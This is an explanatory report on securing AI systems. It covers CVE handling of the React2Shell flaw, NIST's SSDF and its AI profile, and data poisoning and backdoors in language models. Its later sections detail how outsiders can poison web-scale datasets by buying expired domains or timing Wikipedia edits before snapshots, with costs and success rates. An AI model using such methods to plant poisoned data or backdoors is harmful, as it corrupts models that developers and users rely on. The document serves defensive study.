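# Secure software development for AI systems: managing vulnerabilities in training data, models and serving software

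## How software is secured and patched, and how an AI system differs

Secure software development is the practice of designing, writing, testing and maintaining software so that attackers find few flaws in it and its makers can quickly repair those that remain. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids, such as hand over private files. A patch is a change to the software, or a new version of it, that removes a vulnerability. Companies, volunteers and governments have built a shared routine for handling vulnerabilities and patches, with private reports, public identifiers, severity scores and deadlines. This routine covers much of an AI system, because AI systems run on ordinary software. It works much less well for the model, whose behaviour comes from training on an enormous amount of data rather than from code that people wrote line by line.

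### One vulnerability, from report to repair

A flaw from late 2025 illustrates the routine and, because it has nothing to do with AI, provides a baseline for comparison. React is a free software library that developers use to build websites. Part of it, React Server Components, runs on the website's server. React (2025) explained in *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* that an attacker could send such a server a malicious web request and, without logging in, take control of what it ran. This is called remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine over a network. The flaw was in React's deserialization, the step in which a program turns a stored file or network message back into objects it can work with.

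Lachlan Davidson, the researcher who discovered the flaw, reported it on November 29 through the bug bounty programme of Meta, the company where React began. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's security staff confirmed the report the next day. By December 1 the React team had a fix and was testing it with hosting companies and other open-source projects that build on React. The team published the patched versions and announced the flaw on December 3. Reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it before making it public is called coordinated disclosure. If the team had announced the flaw earlier, attackers would have known where to look before operators had a patch to install.

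The announcement carried an identifier, CVE-2025-55182. A CVE is the public identifier for one known vulnerability, and it lets researchers, vendors and customers confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers. The authority closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to issue one. The maker did so in this case, and NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists Facebook, Inc. as the sender of the record. A supplier that is not a numbering authority can apply to MITRE, a nonprofit that is the issuer of last resort. The discoverer can apply if the supplier will not. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authority must publish the record within 72 hours of making the identifier public, and products that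 share the same vulnerable code share one CVE.

React's flaw also had a CVSS score of 10.0. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of questions. These cover whether the attack can come over a network, whether the attacker needs an account or help from a victim, and how badly a successful attack would harm the system's secrecy, integrity or availability. The numbering authority often supplies the score. The US standards institute NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to add its own score to every CVE. NIST (2026) stopped doing this routinely in April, after submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025, and now adds details only to the CVEs it considers most important. Operators therefore rely more on the scores that suppliers give their own flaws.

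A patch protects a server only once the server's operator installs it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, treat patching as preventive maintenance, "a cost of doing business". Many operators had React's faulty packages without having chosen them, because popular frameworks such as Next.js include them. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) describes a manual check in which the operator opens the folder of a project's installed packages, looks for four names and compares their version numbers with the affected range. Several hosting companies had put temporary protections in place, but React told users not to depend on them.

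Researchers at Amazon's cloud division saw attackers using the flaw within hours, according to SC Media's *React2Shell lands on CISA’s KEV list*. On December 5 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and a copy of the entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-55182* gives December 12 as the due date for a fix. About a week after the disclosure, half of the exposed vulnerable installations were still unpatched, according to CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims*.

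The KEV catalog lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, which a CVSS score does not show. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. A failed attack on a decoy machine counts as exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing demonstration code does not. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set their patching priorities by four factors: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. CyberScoop reported that when all four apply, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must also look for signs of an earlier break-in. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*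 (2026) notes that the guidance does not deal with vulnerabilities that have no patch.

Checking that React's repair worked took longer than making it. Outside researchers tried to get around the fix. *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React, 2025), published on December 11, reported that the fix held but that the researchers had found two more flaws in the same packages. One let a malicious request hang the server (CVSS 7.5), and the other could reveal source code (5.3). The first fix for the hanging problem missed a case, which got its own CVE, and people who had installed versions 19.0.2, 19.1.3 or 19.2.2 had to update again. The React team called follow-up discoveries like these "generally a sign of a healthy response cycle", which seems right, since the alternative is that attackers find the flaws. Patching doesn't remove an attacker who has already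 got in, so the KEV entry included an instruction to check React servers for signs of compromise after patching.

### The Secure Software Development Framework

Most of that routine begins once a flaw is in released software. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) also covers the work before release. It lists secure development practices in four groups.

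"Prepare the Organization" covers people, rules and tools. A company might require its suppliers to provide provenance data, the record of where each component came from and who changed it. One common form is a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the components in a product. With one, many React users would not have had to search through their folders. "Protect the Software" is about preventing tampering. A producer can publish a cryptographic hash of each release, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. "Produce Well-Secured Software" covers design, coding and testing, including fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks. The last group, "Respond to Vulnerabilities", deals with the flaws that are expected to get through. After fixing one, the producer searches the rest of the code for similar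 flaws without waiting for an outsider to report them.

The framework is voluntary outside government, and it describes outcomes, leaving each organisation to choose its tools. Souppaya and colleagues count insecure settings and mistaken assumptions about whom to trust as vulnerabilities, along with coding errors. They also stress "shifting left", the principle that security work costs less the earlier it is done. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft revision by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), would add two practices, one on continual improvement and one on reliable updates. In April 2026 NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final, alongside a companion profile for AI model development.

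### The parts of an AI system

An assistant built on a large language model goes through several stages before it reaches its user. The first is data collection, in which the developer assembles a training corpus, which is all the data used to train the model. Much of a typical corpus is text that automated programs have copied from the public web.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The software shows the model text from the corpus and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make this quantity small:

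$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the corpus, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Every token adds one term to the same sum. Unless the developer counts some sources more heavily, a sentence from an encyclopedia affects the weights in the same way as a sentence from an anonymous forum post.

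Post-training turns the result into an assistant or agent, using far smaller sets of example conversations, ratings of answers and practice tasks. The finished weights are a set of large files. A serving engine, such as the open-source program vLLM, loads them and answers requests. Many organisations also run a gateway program, such as LiteLLM, which passes requests from their applications to one or more models and keeps the access keys in one place. The user types a prompt and may attach documents that somebody else wrote.

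| Stage | Code | Data | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Crawlers and filters | Web pages, books, program code | Developer (code); mostly strangers (data) |
| Pretraining | Training software | The training corpus | Developer, using many open-source libraries |
| Post-training | Training and grading software | Example answers, ratings, practice tasks | Developer's staff, contractors, other models |
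| Weights | Sometimes loading scripts packed with the files | Billions of numbers | Developer, or someone who altered a public copy |
| Serving engine | The engine and its libraries | Weights and incoming requests | Open-source project or vendor; a host runs it |
| Gateway | Routing software | Requests, access keys, usage records | Open-source project or vendor; host or customer runs it |
| User | The application and its tools | Prompts, documents, answers | Application maker (code); users and third parties (data) |

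Everything in the second column is ordinary software. A serving engine can have the same kind of deserialization flaw as React, and its maintainers can issue a CVE and a patch in the same way. This process is harder to apply to what is in the third column.

### What the ordinary routine does not cover

Training data shapes a model's behaviour, as code shapes a program's. In React, a message from outside could act as instructions only because of a mistake, which the patch fixed. In training, outside text influences how the finished model behaves by design. For code, Souppaya and colleagues suggest that a named owner review and approve every change that others make. Nobody can review a training corpus that way. A person reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words, and large corpora contain several trillion. Developers filter the data automatically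 and read samples, so a small amount of bad material has a good chance of never being read by a person.

Developers cannot fix a flaw in a model's weights by correcting a line of source code. React's engineers could change the code that decoded messages and give it a new version number, so any operator could tell a safe copy from an unsafe one. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, each of which contributes to many behaviours. The developer can train the model further on corrective examples, but this may suppress the behaviour only on the inputs that someone thought to test, and it can disturb other behaviour. Putting filters around the model leaves the flaw in place. Removing the offending data and training again from the start is the most thorough option, but it is very expensive for a large model. Shifting left therefore matters even more here than in ordinary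 software, because dealing with a bad document costs least before the model is trained on it.

Responsibility is also divided, because one organisation may build the model, a second host it and a third use it. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that runs on a cloud company's servers and uses weights from an AI lab. The hospital's staff may notice dangerous answers, but they have no access to the training corpus. The cloud company can patch the serving engine but cannot repair the weights. The lab can train a better model, but if it released the weights publicly, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded and modified. Souppaya and colleagues foresaw part of this problem for cloud services, and they advise customers to agree with their providers on who carries out each practice and how the provider will show that it has done so. Central hosting has one advantage over the React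 case, because a host can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, whereas React's repair had to wait for each operator to apply it.

Software vulnerability identifiers apply only partly to AI systems. Under the CVE Program's rules, a numbering authority may not use the fact that a product is AI as its only reason for assigning or refusing a CVE. There is much less agreement on whom to tell about a flaw in a model's behaviour and what would count as fixing it.

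### Poisoning, backdoors and how to measure them

Data poisoning means placing material in a training corpus to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Suppose a travel company trains an assistant partly on posts from a public forum, and the owner of a mediocre hotel fills the forum with messages in which an odd phrase, "copper lantern", comes shortly before praise for his hotel. Those messages are the poison. If the finished assistant recommends the hotel when a question contains "copper lantern", and otherwise answers normally, it has a backdoor, and the phrase is the trigger.

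Poisoning and backdoors can each occur without the other. If the owner had left out the odd phrase and only flooded the forum with praise, he might have biased the assistant's answers for everyone, which would be poisoning without a backdoor. Someone with access to the weights could train a backdoor into them without touching the original training data. Both differ from hiding instructions in a document that a user pastes into a prompt. Those instructions affect only that conversation, while a change to the weights affects every system that uses them.

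Attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour. Suppose a tester writes 200 questions about hotels, adds "copper lantern" to each, and gets a recommendation for the owner's hotel 150 times. The attack success rate is 75%. She should also ask the same 200 questions without the phrase, because an assistant that often recommended the hotel anyway would score high without a backdoor. If the hotel now comes up twice, or 1% of the time, the phrase clearly causes the difference. She could run this test only because she knew the phrase. The company's own testers would have no reason to type "copper lantern", so they would see the hotel recommended only 1% of the time.

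## What the NIST profile for AI development adds and leaves out

In July 2024, NIST adapted the SSDF to AI models in SP 800-218A, a supplement it calls a community profile. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), as the profile is titled, keeps the framework's four groups of practices, adds tasks for training data and weights, and attaches advice about AI to most of the existing tasks. The profile is for organisations that build AI models, organisations that build products on them, and buyers of those products. "Dual-use foundation models" are very large general-purpose models that could help someone do serious harm, for instance by automating cyberattacks.

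Developers can version the code that defines a model and rebuild it exactly. But the final weights exist only after training, and the records of how the data was collected and processed and how the model was trained usually have gaps. Booth and colleagues advise organisations to secure what they can and document what their security practices do not cover.

The profile gives each task a suggested priority of high, medium or low. Most of its advice on the tasks is either a recommendation, which an organisation should follow, or a consideration, which it should think about following.

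### New tasks for data, weights and monitoring

The profile adds one entirely new practice, PW.3, which is meant to keep data that could harm a model's security out of its training. It covers testing data as well as pretraining and post-training data, since anyone who can alter the tests can make a bad model look sound.

Its first task, PW.3.1 (high priority), is to analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it. Booth and colleagues list methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and suggest that a person also review the data. They don't specify how many documents to sample or how much poisoned data a filter can be allowed to miss. In the earlier example, a travel company's forum data contained a hotel owner's messages with the phrase "copper lantern". A filter might flag an odd phrase in hundreds of posts, but a few dozen posts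 in a forum of millions could easily pass as ordinary hotel reviews. The value of PW.3.1 therefore depends on how well the available screening methods work, which we can only learn from experiments.

PW.3.2 (medium) recommends tracking the provenance of data where the developer knows it, and documenting which data have no known provenance. Documenting the gaps is unusual, because a bill of materials for ordinary software is supposed to name every component. A record for a web corpus will always have gaps, and if they are listed, an investigator can see which data nobody can vouch for. The travel company could record the address of each forum page, the date it copied the page and a hash of the text, but probably not who wrote the posts.

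PW.3.3 (medium) is to include adversarial samples in the training and testing data. These are inputs designed to make a model misbehave, such as a document with a hidden instruction to reveal private information. Training on such documents together with the right response can teach the model to ignore the instruction, and testing on others shows whether it does the same with documents it has not seen. Because the samples add hostile material to the developer's own corpus, Booth and colleagues recommend controls on their use. The samples protect only against attacks that somebody has thought of, and the travel company would not have written one containing "copper lantern".

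Two new tasks protect what the developer already holds. PS.1.2 (high priority) covers data. A developer might store a hash of each file and compare it again just before training. This would reveal any change made in between by an intruder or a careless employee. It would not reveal the hotel owner's posts, because they were on the forum before the company copied it and every hash would match. For public data, Booth and colleagues drop confidentiality monitoring but keep integrity monitoring. This makes sense because a public dataset contains no secrets, but changing it can still alter the model.

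PS.1.3 (high) covers protecting weights from theft as well as tampering, since anyone who copies a closed model's files has the model. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping weights apart from training data, giving each person and program only the access their work requires, and adding protections in proportion to the risk. Examples include encryption, approval by more than one person, and machines with no connection to other networks. Under an older task on code storage, they also recommend that people reach the weights only indirectly, and suggest that organisations consider preventing all human access. They recommend storing reward models separately too. A reward model is a program that scores a model's answers during post-training, so an intruder who altered it could change what the main model learns without touching the data or the weights.

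PO.5.3 (high) calls for continuous monitoring of development machines, with alerts when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. A sensible alert might go off when an account that normally reads test results starts copying the model's weights. The task does not cover the servers that later answer customers' requests.

### Additions to existing tasks

Most of the profile consists of additions to tasks that SSDF 1.1 already had. These bear most directly on vulnerabilities:

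| Task | Priority | What the profile adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| PS.2.1 | Medium | Publish hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, and sign changes |
| PS.3.2 | Medium | Track the provenance of a model and its derivatives, including the training libraries |
| PW.4.4 | High | Check the integrity and provenance of acquired models and datasets, and scan and test acquired models |
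| PW.6.1 | Low | Consider file formats that leave less room for malicious content |
| PW.7.2 | High | Scan all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors |
| PW.8.2 | High | Test models, and test again after retraining or adding data sources |
| RV.1.3 | Medium | Include model vulnerabilities in the organisation's disclosure policy |
| RV.2.2 | High | Set criteria for stopping or rolling back a model, and consider the cost of rebuilding it |

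A digital signature lets a buyer confirm that a model's files came from a particular developer and that nobody has changed them since they were signed. It doesn't show how the model behaves. If the travel company signed its assistant, the signature would be valid even though the model contained the backdoor. Signing is most useful for public weights, because a buyer may download a copy that a stranger has altered and re-uploaded.

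Scanning for malware and scanning for backdoors are very different jobs, although PW.7.2 covers both in one sentence. A malware scanner looks for code in a file, often by comparing it with code that researchers have seen before. A backdoor sits in the model's weights, where there is no code to match. Booth and colleagues do not name a method for finding one. NIST was considering adding examples of how to carry out each task to a later version, and this task badly needs them.

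The advice to retest reflects how training works. A programmer who edits one function in ordinary software can often work out which other parts of the program depend on it, but retraining can change any of a model's weights. A model that passed a test in March may therefore fail it in April after training on new customer emails. Booth and colleagues suggest automating these tests where possible, since a developer who retrains every week will not repeat hundreds of checks by hand.

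Task RV.2.2 covers how to respond to a vulnerability found in a model. If retraining would take months, a team should decide beforehand what to do in the meantime. Booth and colleagues recommend written criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version, and they suggest being ready to switch the model off at any time and continue the work by other means. A hospital, for example, might keep a paper procedure for the tasks its AI assistant handles.

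Rolling back a model is less reliable than rolling back a program. If the travel company's previous assistant was trained on the same forum posts, restoring it also restores the backdoor. The company needs a version trained before the posts entered the corpus, and it can identify that version only if it recorded which data went into each model.

### Whether the priorities are right

The profile defines a high-priority task as one that is critically important compared with other tasks. Of the 48 tasks in its table, 21 are rated high, 22 medium and five low. Because nearly half are rated high, the ratings are little help to a small team deciding where to start. The lower ratings are more informative, but two of them look doubtful.

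The profile gives tracking the provenance of data a medium rating, which is reasonable. Knowing where a document came from doesn't reveal whether it is poisoned. The travel company could have had the exact address of every forum post without suspecting any of them. For much web text, the record would be little more than an address and a date. A developer with a limited budget might sensibly spend it on filters first.

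But several high-priority tasks depend on this record. PW.3.1 recommends verifying provenance before using data, which is impossible if nobody has tracked it. A safe rollback also depends on the record, and Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the data afterwards can help identify the root cause of a vulnerability. A developer can run a better filter over an old corpus later, but web pages change and disappear, so a source that nobody wrote down may be impossible to recover. Saving an address, a date and a hash takes little extra work while the crawler is already handling the page. For models trained on web data, that minimal record deserves a high rating. Finding out who wrote each page takes far more work, and even a medium rating seems too high for it.

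The low rating for safe file formats is harder to justify. Some formats, of which Python's pickle is the best known in machine learning, store a model as instructions for rebuilding program objects, so loading the file can run code an attacker has hidden in it. React had the same kind of deserialization problem. Other formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and descriptions of them. The profile mentions the choice of format as a consideration, the weaker form of advice, under a task about compilers and build tools.

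That placement probably explains the rating. Booth and colleagues rated whole tasks, and compiler settings are a minor concern for a product whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights. An unsafe format also poses little risk to a lab that loads only its own files on machines it controls. Many organisations, however, download weights from strangers. For them, the profile gives high priority to scanning, which catches only the malicious code that a scanner recognises, and low priority to formats that cannot contain such code. Using a safe format is more dependable than scanning, and flaws in model loading have recurred in serving software. An organisation that loads other people's models should therefore treat the format as a high priority. It should also separately inspect any scripts that come with the weights, because the format does not protect against malicious code in those scripts.

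### A starting point for each organisation

Organisations can change the ratings in this way. Booth and colleagues describe the profile as "not a checklist to follow" and expect users to adapt or omit items according to risk, cost, feasibility and applicability.

The argument for this approach is that the profile's users have very different jobs. A firm that fine-tunes a model on 3,000 of its own support conversations can have an employee read all of them. A lab with a corpus of several trillion words cannot, and a hospital that buys a finished assistant never sees the corpus. A fixed rule that a person must review all training data would suit only the firm. Fixed rules also encourage token compliance. If a checklist required a scan for backdoors, a developer could satisfy the requirement by running any scanner and learn almost nothing.

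The profile sets no minimum, so a buyer learns very little from a claim to follow it. Two labs could both make that claim even if one had recorded the source of every document and the other had dropped PW.3.2 as infeasible. The profile does keep the SSDF's advice that buyers and suppliers agree on their duties, and Booth and colleagues mention records that developers' tools can produce, such as signed statements about the integrity and provenance of a dataset. A buyer should ask its supplier for these records and for a list of the tasks it left out, with reasons. A risk-based profile is better than a checklist if the buyer has that list, but otherwise the buyer has to trust the supplier's judgement.

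M3AAWG, an industry association that works against online abuse, commented that the draft profile referred many times to the ordinary software life cycle, and suggested a framing specific to AI. NIST kept the general life cycle in the final version for consistency with SSDF 1.1 and encouraged organisations to adapt it to their own machine-learning process. This makes the profile easier to adopt for companies that already use the SSDF, but it also gives the profile the same limits in scope.

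### Deployment and maintenance

The profile covers finding data, training and evaluating models, and building them into other software. It excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, as well as most data management outside development. It therefore offers little guidance on maintaining a serving engine.

While the cloud company that hosts the hospital's assistant is building the service, the profile gives it useful advice on checking components and handling inputs and outputs carefully. Once the service is running, Booth and colleagues recommend that the company log and analyse the model's inputs and outputs and watch vulnerability databases for news about machine-learning frameworks and libraries. They offer no AI-specific advice on how soon to patch the engine, which networks should be able to reach it, or when to take the service offline because no patch exists yet. The profile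 also adds nothing to the SSDF's tasks on secure default settings and on searching for similar flaws after fixing one, both of which matter a great deal for young serving projects that change every few weeks.

Ordinary security guidance fills part of this gap. The engine's maintainers are software producers, so the SSDF applies to them directly, and the cloud company can use NIST's patching guide. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has organisations set a time limit for installing security updates. NIST revised the catalogue in 2025 to address patches and updates, and Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security* notes that the new release also comes in machine-readable formats. All of this guidance applies whether or not the software serves a model, so the cloud company's security staff can treat the engine like any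 other program exposed to a network.

For data, the main addition is guidance that CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies abroad issued in May 2025. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security*, it covers the data supply chain, poisoned data, and data drift, the growing mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The agencies recommend keeping training data in a digitally signed database, documenting additions to it, and attaching metadata that identifies sources. They also advise organisations that obtain models from others to choose suppliers who can formally certify the integrity of their data. This advice is firmer than PW.3.2, which lets a developer record that it doesn't know where its data came from.

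The agencies also recommend screening all incoming data for malicious and inaccurate material. CPO Magazine considers this impractical for large language models but practical for smaller, single-purpose systems, which is fair if screening means checking every document thoroughly. Automated filters can process a web-scale corpus, but they cannot confirm that each page is accurate. The guidance is also of limited use for telling drift from poisoning. It associates drift with a slow loss of accuracy and poisoning with sudden problems, but the hotel owner's backdoor would cause neither, since the assistant answers normally until someone types the phrase.

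The same guidance builds on *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the National Security Agency and its partners published in 2024 for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed. That document covers the stage that SP 800-218A leaves out. NIST has also been drafting material on this stage. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls for particular uses of AI, including AI agents. In December 2025 it published a draft AI profile for its general Cybersecurity Framework.

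The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, covers more of the life cycle in one place. The European standards body ETSI used it as the basis for TS 104 223, a technical specification of baseline security requirements. The two documents share 13 principles, which run from design through deployment and maintenance to the end of a system's life. Developers are to provide security updates where possible, tell operators about them, and treat a major update as a new version of the model, with fresh security testing. The code is voluntary, but its division of duties between developers and operators would give the hospital, the cloud company and the lab a clearer starting point for a contract than SP 800-218A does.

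### The status of the profile and of SSDF 1.2

NIST wrote the profile because Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but this did not withdraw the profile, which NIST had issued under its responsibilities in a 2014 information security law. NIST published a draft on April 29, 2024 and the final version on July 26, and its publication history shows no later change (NIST, 2024). A January 2025 copy of the project page still described the profile as supporting the order (NIST, 2025). By April 2026, NIST had removed that line from its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page but kept the profile.

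The profile is therefore current guidance with no executive order behind it. Private organisations can choose whether to use it, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act set manufacturers a reporting deadline of September 11, 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). The profile takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the revoked order, so NIST will probably need to write a new definition if it revises the document.

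NIST is revising the SSDF itself under a different order, Executive Order 14306 of June 2025. Baker Tilly's *Critical highlights from President Trump’s latest Executive Order 14306 on cybersecurity* says the order also covers secure patch deployment and the management of AI vulnerabilities. NIST released the draft of SSDF 1.2 on December 17, 2025 and took comments until the end of January. NIST slides gave March 31, 2026 as the target for the final version, but version 1.1 was still in force when that date passed.

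The draft of version 1.2 does not incorporate the AI profile. Its table lists PW.3 as a retired number, formerly used for a practice on third-party software, while the profile uses PW.3 for its practice on training data. A supplier that says it follows PW.3 should specify which document it means. The draft's practice on preventing tampering covers code but omits the profile's extension to data and weights. The draft also has no equivalent of the profile's PO.5.3. A developer who replaced both current documents with version 1.2 would lose every task written for training data.

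The draft does offer better advice on updates, which helps with serving software. Under a new practice, PS.4, Booth and colleagues recommend testing each update in conditions like those of real customers, releasing it in stages and providing a way to roll it back if it fails. A host with 50 servers might update one, watch its error rate and then update the rest. Staging a security patch is risky because the unpatched servers remain exposed, and attackers used the React flaw within hours of its disclosure. The host should therefore keep the stages very short. Rolling back can also reopen the flaw that the patch closed, so the draft includes protection against unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions.

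Two smaller changes would also be useful to AI developers. The draft extends the search for undetected vulnerabilities to a program's default and other common configurations, which matters for an engine that many operators install without changing the settings. It also adds a periodic review of decisions to manage a vulnerability without an update. Model developers often make such decisions because a filter in front of a model is much cheaper than retraining. A scheduled review would require them to check whether the filter still works and whether the next training run could remove the problem.

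## How outsiders can get material into a web-scale dataset

The hotel owner in the earlier example had to hope that the travel company would copy the forum where he posted. For years, most researchers studying data poisoning assumed that an attacker could put bad examples into a training corpus, and asked what effect the examples would have. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an outsider with little money and no inside help could get them in. They found two ways, both of which exploit how people publish and collect large datasets.

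### Buying addresses that a dataset already lists

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only an index, which lists a web address and a caption for each image. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. The maintainers therefore do not have to store hundreds of terabytes or redistribute other people's photographs, which can raise privacy and copyright problems. LAION-400M, a 2021 dataset of 408 million images, is distributed this way.

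The content at an address can change after the dataset's index is made. Suppose the dataset's maintainer listed a photo from a gardening club's website in 2021 with the caption "apple tree in blossom". A year later the club stops paying for its domain name and a stranger buys it. He can put any picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets his picture with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the person downloading see different things at the same address. The attacker cannot edit the captions, but he can choose which domains to buy based on the captions listed for their images.

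To measure how much of this material was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. They ranked the buyable domains by cost per image. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images at 0.15 cents each.

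With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets, according to the paper's text. The table in the paper's current version gives a slightly lower range, 0.01% to 0.61%, and puts LAION-400M at 0.05%, or about 204,000 images at half a cent each. The price per image rises with the budget because the attacker first buys the domains that host the most images per dollar.

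Older datasets were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released on August 30, 2022, during the study. That day, an attacker could already have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting image addresses, and some of the earliest had expired before they finished.

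Buying a domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset, so the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests that reached them. Search engines and other crawlers also visit old addresses. To exclude them, the researchers counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for the dataset's images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. The researchers answered every request with a "not found" error, but an attacker could have sent any content.

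They also tested whether such a small share of a dataset could affect a model. They put their own images into a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing images at addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000, and trained a model on that copy to match images with captions. Each attack used 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They tried to make the model give a particular picture a wrong label, such as "apple", and succeeded for six of ten pictures. They also tried to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and succeeded for nine of ten.

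Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since a dataset's release. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of about 3.3 million images. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. None of the few thousand domains they checked in LAION-400M looked malicious.

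### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live site, but it publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. The English edition starts a new snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on a page when it was copied. An attacker who knows when a page will be copied can therefore make a malicious edit shortly before. Even if editors then remove the edit from the site, it stays in the snapshot and in any corpus that includes the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

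The timing turned out to be easy to predict. Wikipedia's software copied articles in a fixed order and at nearly the same pace each time, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, published live statistics on its progress. For most articles, the researchers' forecast was within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time. They then estimated how often a well-timed edit would get into the snapshot. An edit fails if it comes after the copying, or if an editor reverses it first, so the share that succeeds is

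$$A = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} b_i\,(1 - r_i)$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, $b_i$ is 1 if the edit to article $i$ comes before the copying and 0 if after, and $r_i$ is the probability that an editor reverses the edit before the copying. The researchers made no edits. They took the reversal times from 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history and, wherever the copying time was uncertain, assumed the worst case for the attacker.

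An attacker could poison an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, with estimates as high as 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied. Datasets in languages other than English also often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

By a cautious estimate, a single malicious edit to Wikipedia has a 6.5% chance of getting into a snapshot, so an attacker would need about 770 edits to get 50 poisoned articles into one. Nobody could poison 6.5% of the whole site, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans those who abuse it. Editors would probably notice even 770 malicious edits, but they could not remove the results from a snapshot that people had already downloaded.

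### Hashes and delays

To defend against split-view poisoning, the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of every image along with its address. The downloading software hashes each image it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. In the gardening club's case, the maintainer computes the hash while the club still owns the domain, so the software detects any later change to the image.

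Harmless edits also change an image's hash, such as when a website compresses its photos to load faster or crops them to fit a new layout. Carlini and colleagues had the original images of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and compared them with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would have discarded 1.8 million images, 62% of those still online, even though the researchers had found no attack in the dataset. A perceptual hash changes little when an image looks nearly the same, so it would keep more of them, but attackers can craft images that fool it.

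Six of the ten datasets, all from just two families (Conceptual Captions and LAION), now come with hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check is optional, and LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional too. Users have a reason to leave the check off, since a dataset that loses most of its images will usually produce a worse model.

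Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. A developer who trains on a listed dataset should turn on hash checking and measure how much data it discards. If the loss is too great, a reasonable compromise is to drop only the images on domains that have changed owners since the dataset listed them. This would stop the cheapest form of the attack, but it would not catch a hacked website.

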